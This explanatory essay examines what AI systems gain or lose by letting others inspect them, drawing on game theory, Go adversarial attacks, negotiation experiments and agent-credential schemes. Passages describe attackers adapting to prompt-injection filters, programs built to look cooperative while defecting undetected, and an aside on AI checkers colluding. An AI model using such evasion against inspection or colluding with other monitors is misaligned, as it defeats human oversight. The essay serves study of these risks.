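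Wang's attackers needed a copy of the system to practise on more than they needed to read its internals. A counterpart that receives a system's weights can play thousands of practice games against it. It can also calculate how each small change in its own behaviour would affect the system's response, which Wang's attackers couldn't do. A counterpart can't practise this way if it inspects the system once, in a sealed environment, and leaves with only a verdict.

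Letting others read one system can also expose similar systems to attack. One of Wang's colleagues, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from the attacker's games and used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Other people have beaten FineArt the same way, although its owner, Tencent, keeps its code private.

Go is a contest with one winner, so these results may exaggerate the danger to a system that mostly trades. But AI agents face a similar problem when they read text in which attackers have hidden instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against such attacks, argues that attackers can get past filters for suspicious text by adapting to the filter they face. They could do the same with a threat classifier they were able to read. The most robust defences in the test restricted where an agent could get the inputs for its actions. A readable system would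 similarly be safer with limits that still work when an opponent knows about them.

### Bargaining positions leak

An AI agent that negotiates for someone often has to know things that the other side shouldn't. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who wants to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $400. If neither agent knows the other's limit, they might settle on $700, which is $300 less than the most the buyer would pay. A seller's agent that has read the buyer's instructions could hold out for $950, which is only $50 less.

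Instructions can also reveal how long an agent will hold out. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over supply contracts. How patient an agent was instructed to be had the strongest influence on how the two sides split the gains, and accounted for 90% of the variation that Liang and Xu could explain. An opponent that reads impatient instructions can wait for the agent to concede, so agents lose most from being readable when they are more willing to concede than their opponents assume. But an agent with very patient instructions might gain by showing them, just as a system that has bound itself to demand 6 gains if others can read the commitment.

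Erdogan and colleagues tested what happens when both sides can see each other's values. They used ten language models, mostly in games between copies of the same model, and compared rough information with exact figures. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time. With rough information, they know only how the buyers rank by value and the sellers by cost. In the swapping game, two agents exchange resources, and with rough information each knows which resource the other prefers, but not by how much. The table shows the share of possible gains the agents achieved.

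| Game | Model | Rough information | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auction** | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| **Auction** | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| **Swapping** | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| **Swapping** | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |

In the auctions, agents that saw each other's exact values demanded too much. For example, a buyer who values an item at 80 and sees that it costs the seller 40 might bid 45, while the seller, seeing the 80, asks for 75. They don't trade, so they lose a possible combined gain of 40. In the swapping game, several models that saw exact values made more counteroffers that increased their own gain but reduced the total. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with exact values, partly because it found better swaps.

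Both sides received the same kind of information in these games, so the figures show how shared knowledge can damage a deal, but not how much one side loses when only its secrets leak, as in the $950 example.

Agents that keep their instructions private still reveal a lot. In *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of privacy in negotiations between AI agents, GPT-5 leaked 25% of its private information even with explicit instructions about what to protect, and GPT-4 leaked 56%. Newer models may leak less, but an opponent can also learn from how quickly an agent makes concessions. A system that lets an opponent read it therefore gives up only the information the opponent would not have learned anyway.

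### What others can read, they can copy

Anyone who reads all of a neural network's weights and knows how the network is built can run a copy of it, unless something prevents them from keeping the weights. An owner who shows only a system's answers or reasoning traces still gives rivals material for training a new model to imitate it, a practice developers call distillation.

Copying can destroy the advantage that an inspection was meant to prove. In the earlier bargaining example, the strong side would win a war with probability 0.7 and lose 0.1 by fighting, so it could hold out for 0.6 of the prize. If its strength comes from better planning software, the inspector could copy that software while checking it. If the copy made the two sides equally strong, war would be worth only 0.4 to the inspected side, and the inspector would no longer have to offer it more than that. Conditional disclosure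 would prevent this loss only if it also stopped the inspector from using the copy.

The weights may also contain other people's secrets. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* that a trained model's behaviour is inseparable from its training data. Publishing only part of the weights, or only letting outsiders ask the model questions, still risks exposing that data.

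Companies often argue that too much disclosure would discourage investment in new technology. Hall and colleagues reply that companies said the same about computer security, and that growing openness there doesn't seem to have crippled the industry. The comparison may be too optimistic. A company can publish its encryption method and still sell the products that use it, but publishing a model's weights gives away much of what customers pay for. Some AI developers, such as Meta, have released models openly anyway, so this loss doesn't always outweigh the benefits.

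### Readable designs may perform worse

Developers can make a model easier to understand by using fewer parameters, dividing it into modules, or building in features that human experts chose. These choices rule out other designs, some of which may work better.

Leskelä discusses a 2019 argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that choosing a readable model often sacrifices less accuracy than it seems to. Many models may perform a prediction task about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that people can understand at least one. If a hundred models predict equally well which borrowers will repay a loan, a bank loses no accuracy by using the clearest one.

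Leskelä doubts that this argument extends to general systems, especially if they compete and have to use computing power efficiently. A readable general system would have to match its rivals on a huge range of tasks at a similar running cost, and far fewer designs could do that. But she thinks intelligence may have compact building blocks that nobody has discovered yet. In that case, the most readable design might also be one of the most efficient.

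A less capable design performs worse even on tasks that don't involve other systems. Suppose being readable reduces a system's output by 5% on every task, and deals with other systems make up a tenth of its output. Those deals would have to become about 50% more valuable to make up for the loss, and more valuable still to make up for the work of proving that the code others read is the code that runs.

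### What a readable system might gain

Deals could become more valuable if others trust readable systems with more. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested a version of this idea. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either splits them equally with another player or keeps them all. Each player has published a short text explaining how it decides when it is the dictator, and its decision can depend on the other player's text. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both texts and determines what the dictator does.

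Nine strategies played both roles against each other and against copies of themselves. A player that receives v units scores ln(1 + v), so each additional unit counts for less. Taking all 60 is worth 4.11 and receiving 30 is worth 3.43. Sharing therefore costs the dictator only 0.68 but gives the other player 3.43, so one share received makes up for about five shares given. The best three strategies and the worst two were:

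| Strategy | Rule | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| **Mirror** | Share with anyone who would share with me | 59.1 |
| **Cooperation coalition** | Share with cooperators, unless they are too generous to others who take | 59.0 |
| **Chivalry** | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| **Generous** | Always share | 48.1 |
| **Selfish** | Always take | 40.4 |

The other four strategies were also conditional and scored between 52.9 and 56.3. Selfish took everything in every round, but only Generous shared with it. A strategy also benefits from being easy to understand. It loses 3.43 if another player mistakes it for a selfish strategy and refuses to share, about five times what it loses by sharing with the wrong player.

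Two strategies could read each other correctly and still not cooperate. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous shares even with Selfish, and Chivalry takes from any strategy that would take from Generous. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry therefore took from each other, although both shared with Mirror and with copies of themselves, and both took from Selfish.

The five-to-one ratio depends on the payoffs. If every unit counted equally, sharing would mean losing 30 and receiving a share would mean gaining 30, a ratio of one to one. The choice of judge mattered less, since two other language models matched the original judge on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions.

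The judge also carries out each text as written, so a player can't publish one rule and follow another. Because every player has to publish its strategy, the tournament shows which strategies do well among readable players, but not what a player gains by becoming readable. Reading real code may also be much less useful than reading a short description. Glass mentions a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code, and the top three programs ignored the code and played randomly.

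### Does secrecy protect a system?

Computer security researchers have long considered secrecy a poor defence. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should cause no trouble if the enemy captured it. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design can make attacks harder. But its flaws remain, fewer outsiders can help find them, and owners who rely on secrecy may feel safer than they are. The US standards agency NIST therefore holds public competitions for new encryption methods that require entrants to publish their full designs.

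Experience with Go partly supports this view. FineArt's private code didn't protect it, and KataGo's developers began training against the ring attack only after Wang and colleagues published it.

But the argument is weaker for learned systems. A good encryption method keeps everything that has to stay secret in a short key, which its owner can replace if it leaks. A neural network has no equivalent, because its abilities, its mistakes and traces of its training data are mixed together in the weights. Public scrutiny can also miss flaws. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weakness before they trained a program to look for one.

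Developers can often fix an ordinary software bug once someone reports it, but the fixes to KataGo worked only until someone trained a new attacker. Hall and colleagues mention a suggestion that AI may resemble biosecurity more than computer security, because vulnerabilities in AI, like those in biosecurity, are hard to fix. They also say that publishing the measure a system tries to maximise can make it less useful, because people learn to game the measure, a problem they think has no good parallel in security. For example, if a negotiating system reveals how it scores a partner's reliability, unreliable partners can practise getting a high score.

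Security researchers usually report a flaw to the developer before publishing it, which leaves time for a fix. In a negotiation, the reader may stand to profit from the flaw and so have little reason to report it. The case for letting independent testers examine a system early is therefore stronger than the case for showing it to a rival just before a deal.

### Showing less

A system might give up less by revealing a single property, such as whether any price would suit both sides. Erdogan and colleagues tested this in a game where a buyer and a seller bargain over one item. Failing to agree scores 0, and splitting the gains equally scores 1. When the agents knew only that a deal was possible, both Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Sol averaged 0.71. When they knew each other's exact price limits, Grok 4.7 fell to 0.17 while GPT-6 Sol rose to 0.83. How much to reveal may therefore depend on which system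 is reading. The experimenters also guaranteed that a deal was possible, whereas real systems would have to prove it.

A system can also make its behaviour harder to interpret. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) describes an agent negotiating the price of health insurance for a customer with a private budget of $3,000. The insurer may work out the budget from the agent's offers and their timing. Adding carefully chosen randomness to the agent's behaviour made such guesses 43–50% less accurate, and about 90% of negotiations still succeeded. But the randomness doesn't help if the insurer can read the budget in the agent's instructions.

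Another option is to let a third party read both sides. A mediator could see the buyer's and seller's price limits and suggest a price without revealing either limit. Leskelä describes how third-party help might work without a single powerful arbitrator. Suppose systems A and C can't verify each other's promises, but A can trust B because they share many modules, and B can trust C because they have a long history. A and C could then check their agreement through B.

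Leskelä presents this as a rough sketch, since it depends on the right links of trust already existing or someone creating them. B might also misuse what it learns about A and C, or demand payment for its help. Leskelä mentions the Myerson value, a method for dividing gains that gives more to players who connect others. If A and C could gain 10 together but only with B's help, this method would give all three 3.33 each. If A and C could trust each other directly and split the gains equally, they would get 5 each.

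## Would AI systems be pushed into becoming inspectable?

An AI system may have good reasons to keep its code private, but others may wonder what it is hiding. If they offer worse terms to systems that refuse inspection, a system may accept inspection even though it would rather stay private. In a process called unraveling, each system that accepts makes those still refusing look worse, which gives the next one a reason to accept too.

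### How silence becomes bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, but only the seller knows how many. He can stay silent but he can't lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and hold him to his word. If he says nothing, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. If he says "at least six", they can conclude that there are exactly six, since with seven he would have said "at least seven". Because buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, he does best by telling them the exact number.

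The same could happen with AI systems. Suppose there are four equally common types of system, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 to a partner. Each system can prove its type for free, and partners pay any system that doesn't do so the average value of all such systems.

1. If every system is silent, each gets 2.5. Types 3 and 4 can get more by disclosing, so they do.
2. Only types 1 and 2 are still silent, so silence now earns 1.5. Type 2 discloses and gets 2.
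3. Only type 1 is left, and partners pay a silent system 1.

Partners end up knowing every system's type, even though no one required the systems to disclose it. The systems still get 2.5 on average, so disclosure in this example only moves money from types 1 and 2 to types 3 and 4. It would create new value if partners used the information to make better deals or avoid a war.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gets the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about his product but can't misreport them. If communication is free and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer assumes that anything missing is very unfavourable. The salesman also has to know the quality of his product. An AI system may not know the equivalent about itself, since it may be unable to predict what it would do in an unfamiliar situation.

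### Where the process stops

DiGiovanni and Clifton mention several reasons why unraveling can fail. One, which they trace to work by Jovanovic (1982) and others, is that disclosing may reduce a player's payoff. Suppose it reduces the payoff by 0.6 in the example. Type 4 still discloses immediately, because it gets 3.4 by disclosing and 2.5 by staying silent. Type 3 would get only 2.4 by disclosing, so it waits. Once type 4 has disclosed, the payoff for staying silent falls to 2, and type 3 discloses too. That payoff then falls to 1.5. Type 2 would get 1.4 by disclosing, so the process stops with types 1 and 2 silent.

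| | Everyone silent | Disclosure is free | Disclosure costs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Type 1 gets** | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| **Type 2 gets** | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| **Type 3 gets** | 2.5 | 3 | 2.4 |
| **Type 4 gets** | 2.5 | 4 | 3.4 |
| **Average** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Disclosure could go further if partners were more suspicious. If they assume that any silent system is type 1, type 2 would get only 1 by staying silent, so it discloses and is left with 1.4. Both outcomes are stable, but types 1 and 2 are worse off with the more suspicious partners.

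Better AI systems may also lose more by disclosing, because they have more that a reader could copy. If each type loses 40% of its value by disclosing, type 4 keeps only 2.4. That is less than the 2.5 it gets when everyone is silent, so the process doesn't start.

Another reason is that others may not know whether a silent party is able to disclose, an idea that goes back to a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye. Suppose disclosure is free again, but half the systems of each type have no way to prove anything. Types 3 and 4 disclose if they can, so the silent systems are all of types 1 and 2 and half of types 3 and 4. Their average worth is about 2.17, so type 2 does better by staying silent than by proving it is worth 2. It would disclose only if fewer than a third of all systems were unable to.

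This excuse is believable for today's neural networks, which even their developers struggle to interpret. Better interpretation tools would make it less believable, and so increase the pressure on systems that could disclose but don't. Until then, the owner of a mediocre system has some reason to keep it hard to interpret.

Disclosing good news may also reveal something harmful, as when inspectors sent to verify a country's strength would also discover its weak point. A strong country may then refuse inspection as a weak one would, so others learn little about its strength from the refusal.

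In some contests, disclosure doesn't pay even if it is free. Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2010), in *Information sharing in contests*, study two firms competing for a prize, as in a research race. The firm that spends more effort wins, and neither gets its effort back. Before learning how much the prize is worth to it, each firm decides whether to commit to sharing that information with its rival. If the prize is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to each firm, their formulas give these average profits for the firm choosing the row:

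| | Rival shares | Rival keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 16.7 | 11.0 |
| **Keep quiet** | 22.7 | 16.7 |

Each firm does better by keeping quiet, whatever its rival does. The firms might still agree to share, since each makes 16.7 whether both share or neither does. They would then put in less effort, about 13.9 each instead of 16.7, but the firm that values the prize less would sometimes win it. Kovenock and colleagues find that the firms never agree to share if the prize is worth the same to both and each has only part of the evidence about its value.

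In this model, a rival learns nothing from a firm's refusal to disclose, because firms choose whether to disclose before they know what they would be disclosing. Unraveling happens only when parties decide after learning whether their news is good or bad. An AI developer that adopts a policy of secrecy before training a system therefore reveals less by doing so than one that adopts it after seeing the test results.

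A seller who can't prove the quality of a product can sometimes offer a guarantee instead. In Grossman's example, a buyer can't easily check how well a car is built but can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can promise to pay if it does. Buyers then distrust anyone who offers less than a full guarantee. The owner of an AI system could similarly promise compensation if the system breaks an agreement, and others might then insist less on reading its code. This wouldn't work if they couldn't detect a breach or the owner couldn't afford to pay for the damage. Grossman also assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality, whereas a deal between two AI systems can fail because of either system.

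### Do people draw these conclusions?

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a simple laboratory game in which one player, the sender, could reveal private information to another, the receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. Senders predicted these reactions accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on their predictions.

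Credulous partners can stop the unraveling even when disclosure is free. Suppose 70% of partners value any silent system at 2.5, while the rest work out which types are silent. If only types 1 and 2 are silent, the second group values a silent system at 1.5, so it earns 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 2.2 on average. Type 2 would get only 2 by disclosing, so it stays silent.

AI systems might be more suspicious than people. They could follow the argument through all its steps, and copies of one system could share what they had learned from thousands of deals, which would give them the repeated feedback that the players lacked. But language models learn from human writing and might also pick up human credulity. In Bottazzi and Park's experiment, all ten models revealed less after a software tool reported a failed security check, but that report was an explicit warning, so the result doesn't show that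 they would notice when a counterpart had left something out.

AI systems could also be too suspicious. When half of all systems can't prove anything, a silent one is worth 2.17 on average. A partner that has learned to assume the worst of silent systems would offer only 1 and miss many good deals.

### When being able to disclose makes things worse

When disclosure lowers a system's payoff by 0.6, type 3 ends up with 2.4, less than the 2.5 it would get if nobody disclosed. If it refuses, partners will take it for a type 1 or 2, and it will get only 1.5. Only type 4 does better than it would if nobody disclosed. The legal scholar Scott Peppet has similarly argued that disclosing personal information can start out voluntary but stop being so once others hold a refusal against people.

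The damage can be much greater if the other side is an attacker. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, describe a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who doesn't know which chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The payoffs are as follows, with the defender's first:

| | Defender is strong | Defender is weak |
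|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without further information, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2.

Now suppose the defender has an AI that knows whether the defender is strong, can prove it publicly, and always does what is best for the defender at that moment. If the defender is strong, the AI proves it, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3 instead of 2. But the attacker knows the AI would do this, so it takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. A weak defender gets −10 whether the AI stays silent or admits the weakness. On average, the defender gets −3.5, compared with 2 without the AI.

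The AI makes no mistake, and its only goal is to help. But because it always shares good news, the attacker can infer bad news from its silence. Mattsson and colleagues note that the defender would get 2 again if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing in either case.

The result depends on how likely the defender is to be weak. With the same payoffs, the attacker would choose a minor attack if that probability is between 1/3 and 3/4, and in that range the AI's ability to disclose hurts the defender on average. Above 3/4, the attacker would launch a major attack on any defender it knew nothing about. Disclosure then helps, because it saves strong defenders from that attack, and weak ones would have suffered it anyway.

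The attacker also has to be able to see a commitment to silence. It may still take silence as a sign that the defender is weak if it isn't sure the AI would have stayed silent about a strong one. The AI might therefore have to let the attacker inspect its rule for disclosing information, while hiding the information itself. Alternatively, its owner could build it without any means of proving the defender's strength, as long as the attacker could verify that it had none.

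### What others ask AI agents to reveal today

Current AI agents reveal little that could start this process. A2A, a Google protocol that lets agents find and contact one another, has each agent publish an agent card, a short file listing the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements. The publisher can sign the card so that readers can check where it came from and whether anyone has altered it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that operators write these cards themselves. No third party confirms which model an agent runs on, where its training data came from, or whether it behaves as described. A dishonest operator can make the same claims as an honest one, so readers learn little from the claims, and a missing claim isn't suspicious.

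Many agents also carry digital credentials, which a service can check before granting access. Some of these are harder to fake than an agent card because the software that issues them first checks which program is asking and where it is running. Otsuka and colleagues observe that all current methods identify an agent but establish nothing about its weights, its instructions or what it will do next. A service can therefore find out whose agent is calling but not whether the agent will keep a promise.

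The demand for credentials comes mainly from these services and from companies that want to track their own agents. Governments have begun to ask for them too. According to Otsuka and colleagues, guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency requires organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and check their credentials, and China keeps an official record of each registered AI service that is open to the public.

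An agent without credentials may be unable to use a service, but others have little reason to think worse of it. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having their own identities. The rest use shared keys or credentials designed for people. This resembles the example where half the systems can't prove anything, so silence is only weak evidence against them.

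In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026), who works for a technology company, proposes giving each AI agent a certificate that lists its model, tools and permissions. The certificate would also state how closely others could reproduce the agent's output by running the same model on the same input. An agent that did not commit to a level of reproducibility would drop one trust tier and could lose access to sensitive accounts.

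This would penalise agents that can't make the commitment as well as those that won't. In Zhou's tests, repeated runs of Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 out of 1 for how closely they matched each other, while runs of Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.169. An operator who chose Kimi for other reasons might therefore be penalised despite having nothing to hide.

The penalty would also spread to other agents. When agents pass work along a chain, nobody can fully verify the later results if one agent in the middle can't be checked, so Zhou's scheme would lower the trust tier of the agents after it. Those agents would have a reason to avoid partners that refuse to be checked, even if they didn't care what those partners were hiding.

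Penalties for silence can also backfire. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models a seller who has to compensate buyers if he gets caught withholding his estimate of an asset's value. Raising the damages or the chance of getting caught makes him disclose less often, presumably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. A fine paid to the state wouldn't have this effect on buyers.

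Requiring everyone to disclose isn't always better either. In *Where Ignorance is Bliss, 'tis Folly to be Wise*, Denter and Sisak (2010) study contests in which only one side's valuation of the prize is secret and more effort doesn't guarantee victory. Under mild conditions, the two sides waste less effort competing when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory.

### Showing one fact at a time

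Zhou points out that showing a full certificate to another company could reveal which proprietary tools an agent uses. The proposal therefore includes selective disclosure, which uses cryptography to prove chosen statements about a certificate while hiding the rest. For example, an agent could prove that its model is on an approved list without naming the model. Checking such a proof took about 14 milliseconds in Zhou's tests, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for an ordinary certificate.

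Selective disclosure protects secrets, but it also removes a good reason for refusing. If it reduced the cost of disclosure in the four-type example from 0.6 to 0.1, type 2 would keep 1.9 by disclosing, so only type 1 would still stay silent, and its payment would fall from 1.5 to 1.

How much an agent can keep private also depends on who chooses the question. Suppose partners ask only whether a system is worth at least 3, and systems can prove nothing else. Types 3 and 4 both prove it and get 3.5, the average of the two, while types 1 and 2 get 1.5. Partners never learn which type within each pair they are dealing with. But if systems can prove any statement they like, type 4 will prove that it is worth 4 to get 4 instead of 3.5. A system that proves only "at least 3" must then be a type 3. An industry standard that limited what agents could prove might therefore protect their privacy better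 than one that let them prove anything.

Milgrom's condition that the buyer can detect any withholding also matters here. If every certificate has the same ten entries and an agent shows six, the reader can see that four are missing and assume the worst about them. But if an agent can take as many tests as it likes and show only the ones it passed, a reader who sees six passes can't tell whether it took six tests or sixty.

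Even when readers know that an agent is hiding something unfavourable, they may not learn enough to exploit it. Mattsson and colleagues give an example with four equally likely situations. If both sides know which situation they are in, the defender always wins in two of the four and the attacker always wins in the other two. If neither side knows, each has an even chance. An AI that always announces the situation therefore doesn't help the defender, who wins half the time either way. If the AI announces only the two situations that favour the defender, the attacker can infer from its silence that the situation is one of the other two, but not which. The defender still wins half of those contests, and three quarters overall.

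## What changes when inspection is partial or noisy?

Each program in Tennenholtz's game reads the other's entire text without error. Real inspectors will miss some things and misjudge others, but cooperation can survive a surprising number of mistakes.

In the disk-sharing game, mutual cooperation gives each side 2, and defecting against a cooperator gives 3. Suppose each system cooperates unless its inspection shows that the other will defect, and that an inspection catches a switch to defection with probability d. A system that switches gets 3 if the other side doesn't notice and 0 if it does, or 3(1 − d) on average. Cooperation holds if 2 is at least 3(1 − d), which means d is at least 1/3, so inspections can miss up to two thirds of defections without giving either system a reason to defect.

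More generally, let T be the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff from mutual cooperation and P the payoff from mutual defection. Cooperation requires d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the disk-sharing game, this threshold is the cost of sharing divided by the other side's gain. If access to a disk were worth 10 instead of 3, catching one defector in ten would be enough. If it were worth 1.1, inspectors would have to catch about 91% of defectors.

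Inspectors may also raise false alarms. Suppose each side has probability f of mistaking an honest counterpart for a defector, and defects when it does. Two honest systems then get 2(1 − f) each on average, so cooperation requires 2(1 − f) to be at least 3(1 − d).

| Inspection | Defectors caught | False alarms | Honest system gets | Defector gets | Does cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
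| **Lenient** | 30% | 0% | 2.0 | 2.1 | No |
| **Moderate** | 60% | 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | Yes |
| **Strict** | 90% | 50% | 1.0 | 0.3 | Yes |

The strict inspection deters defection, but it also destroys half of what honest systems could have gained.

These calculations treat d as fixed. In practice, a system that plans to defect will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to notice. If they always miss one method, d is effectively 0, even if they catch many clumsier defectors.

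### Deviations that leave no trace

Duclaux and colleagues prove a theorem about this problem. In their model, a program receives a belief about its counterpart instead of the counterpart's text. The belief is a list of programs that the counterpart might be, with a probability for each. A transparency map determines which belief each program produces in its counterpart. With full transparency, the belief puts all the probability on the true program. With no transparency, every program produces the same belief. A given program always produces the same belief, so the map makes no random errors, but two different programs may produce the same one.

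A player has undetectable deviations if she can always replace her program with one that looks the same to the other side but takes whichever action she wants. Suppose both players have them, and both programs cooperate. If one player swaps in a lookalike that defects, the other program receives the same belief as before and still cooperates, so the deviator gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium.

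The same argument works in any game. If both players can deviate without being detected, and neither randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the game without inspection. In the disk-sharing game, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

Inspectors can learn a great deal about a program and still not know whether it will cooperate. They might see every line except the one that chooses between cooperating and defecting, and the program's owner could change that line without their knowledge. Tests leave a similar gap, because a system may behave differently on inputs that nobody tested.

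The theorem assumes that building a lookalike doesn't lower a player's payoff. In the disk-sharing game, defecting unnoticed raises the payoff by only 1, so cooperation could survive if building a convincing lookalike lowered it by more than 1.

### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues also studied partial transparency. They used the disk-sharing payoffs and a library of eight programs. One always cooperates and one always defects. Four simulate how their counterpart would treat certain programs, then decide. The last two look for proofs. DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its counterpart will cooperate, and the other defects only if it can prove that its counterpart will defect.

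A program that receives probabilities for a list of possible counterparts, instead of its counterpart's source code, needs a rule for acting under uncertainty. Each program works out what it would do against every candidate, and cooperates if the ones it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α, which Duclaux and colleagues call the caution parameter. Suppose DupocBot thinks its counterpart is a copy of itself with probability 0.5, the program that always cooperates with probability 0.3, and the one that always defects with probability 0.2. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.8, so it cooperates if α is 0.8 or less. It then risks being exploited by the program that always defects, which can't happen when DupocBot sees its counterpart's true code.

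In the experiment, beliefs favour programs that resemble the true one. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways, by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently and the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's. They measured transparency as the share of the initial uncertainty about the counterpart's identity that inspection removes. Three well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one program out of eight, so a transparency of 1/3 corresponds to about one answer.

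The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution (α) | Resemblance in behaviour | Resemblance in code |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more accurate inspection. At a caution of 1, inspection must be perfect, because any noise leaves some probability that the other program always defects.

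The thresholds are sharp. At a caution of 0.8, with resemblance in behaviour, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47, but full cooperation is also an equilibrium at 0.48. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium at every level of transparency, because two programs that always defect will do so regardless of what they read.

Duclaux and colleagues used replicator dynamics, a model in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common, to see which equilibrium a population would reach. Every simulated population at or above the threshold ended in full cooperation. None did below it, and nearly all of these populations settled on mutual defection. The exceptions were in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where populations kept cycling, with mutual cooperation in about a fifth of encounters.

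### What eight programs can't show

In this experiment, a player who wants to deviate has to pick another of the eight programs in the library, but a real system could write a new one. It might copy a cooperative program and change "cooperate" to "defect" in one place, and a measure based on code would rate the two as almost identical. The thresholds may therefore be much too low for an opponent that designs itself to be misread. Every program in the experiment also has the same level of caution, whereas real systems would choose their own.

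Small changes to the library of programs can affect cooperation even with full transparency. All 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation with the original eight programs. Duclaux and colleagues then added two programs that each cooperate with all programs but one. One of them defects only against DupocBot, which helps the program that always defects compete with DupocBot. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell to 97.5%.

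Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always helps cooperation. Extra information can expose deviations, but it also changes what programs receive as input, and so may change what they do. Their own results give some reason for doubt. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an unsolved problem in logic, about how long a proof has to be to show that another program's search for a proof will fail. The thresholds in the table assume one answer. Under the other, more cautious programs could sustain full cooperation in some ranges of low transparency, but not in the ranges just above them, and then again at high transparency. A slightly clearer view could then destroy a cooperative equilibrium. (Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check each other, where cooperation would be collusion.)

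### Can a tiny error destroy a commitment?

In a transparency map, inspection is blurred but consistent, whereas random errors can cause a different problem. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) studies a leader who moves first and a follower who sees that move imperfectly, and finds that even slight noise eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used a game that shows how this happens. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first:

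| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader goes left** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader goes right** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by matching the leader's move. If she can see it, the leader goes left, she follows, and the leader gets 4.80. If she can't see it, the leader goes right, which gets him more whatever she does. She expects this and goes right too, so he gets only 3.20.

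Now suppose the follower receives a message about the leader's move that is wrong 1% of the time. If she is certain he will go left, she treats a "right" message as a mistake and goes left anyway. But if she ignores the messages, he can go right and get 6.40, so there is no equilibrium in which he definitely goes left. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both go right, as they would if she had no information about his move.

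In Huck and Müller's game, a follower who acts on a false alarm gets 0.80 instead of 2.40, so she has a reason to disregard her own evidence. The disk-sharing game avoids this problem because defecting is the dominant choice, so a system that acts on a false alarm loses nothing.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on ruling out randomisation. If the leader sometimes goes right, the follower has a reason to use the messages about his move. With 1% noise, there is an equilibrium in which he goes left 99% of the time. A message saying "right" is then equally likely to be true or false, and she responds to it by going left 49% of the time. The leader gets 4.78 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation. With 10% noise he gets 4.60. Once the noise exceeds 25%, the messages no longer influence her enough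 to keep him going left, and he loses his advantage.

The same reasoning applies to promises between AI systems. In the earlier example of preventive war, A attacks unless B binds itself to give A half of the second prize. If A were certain that B had bound itself, A would dismiss any inspection showing otherwise as an error, so B could avoid an attack without binding itself. With a 1% error rate, there is an equilibrium in which B binds itself 99.5% of the time and A attacks after about three quarters of the inspections that show B hasn't. War then breaks out about 1% of the time, whereas it would be certain if A couldn't inspect B at all.

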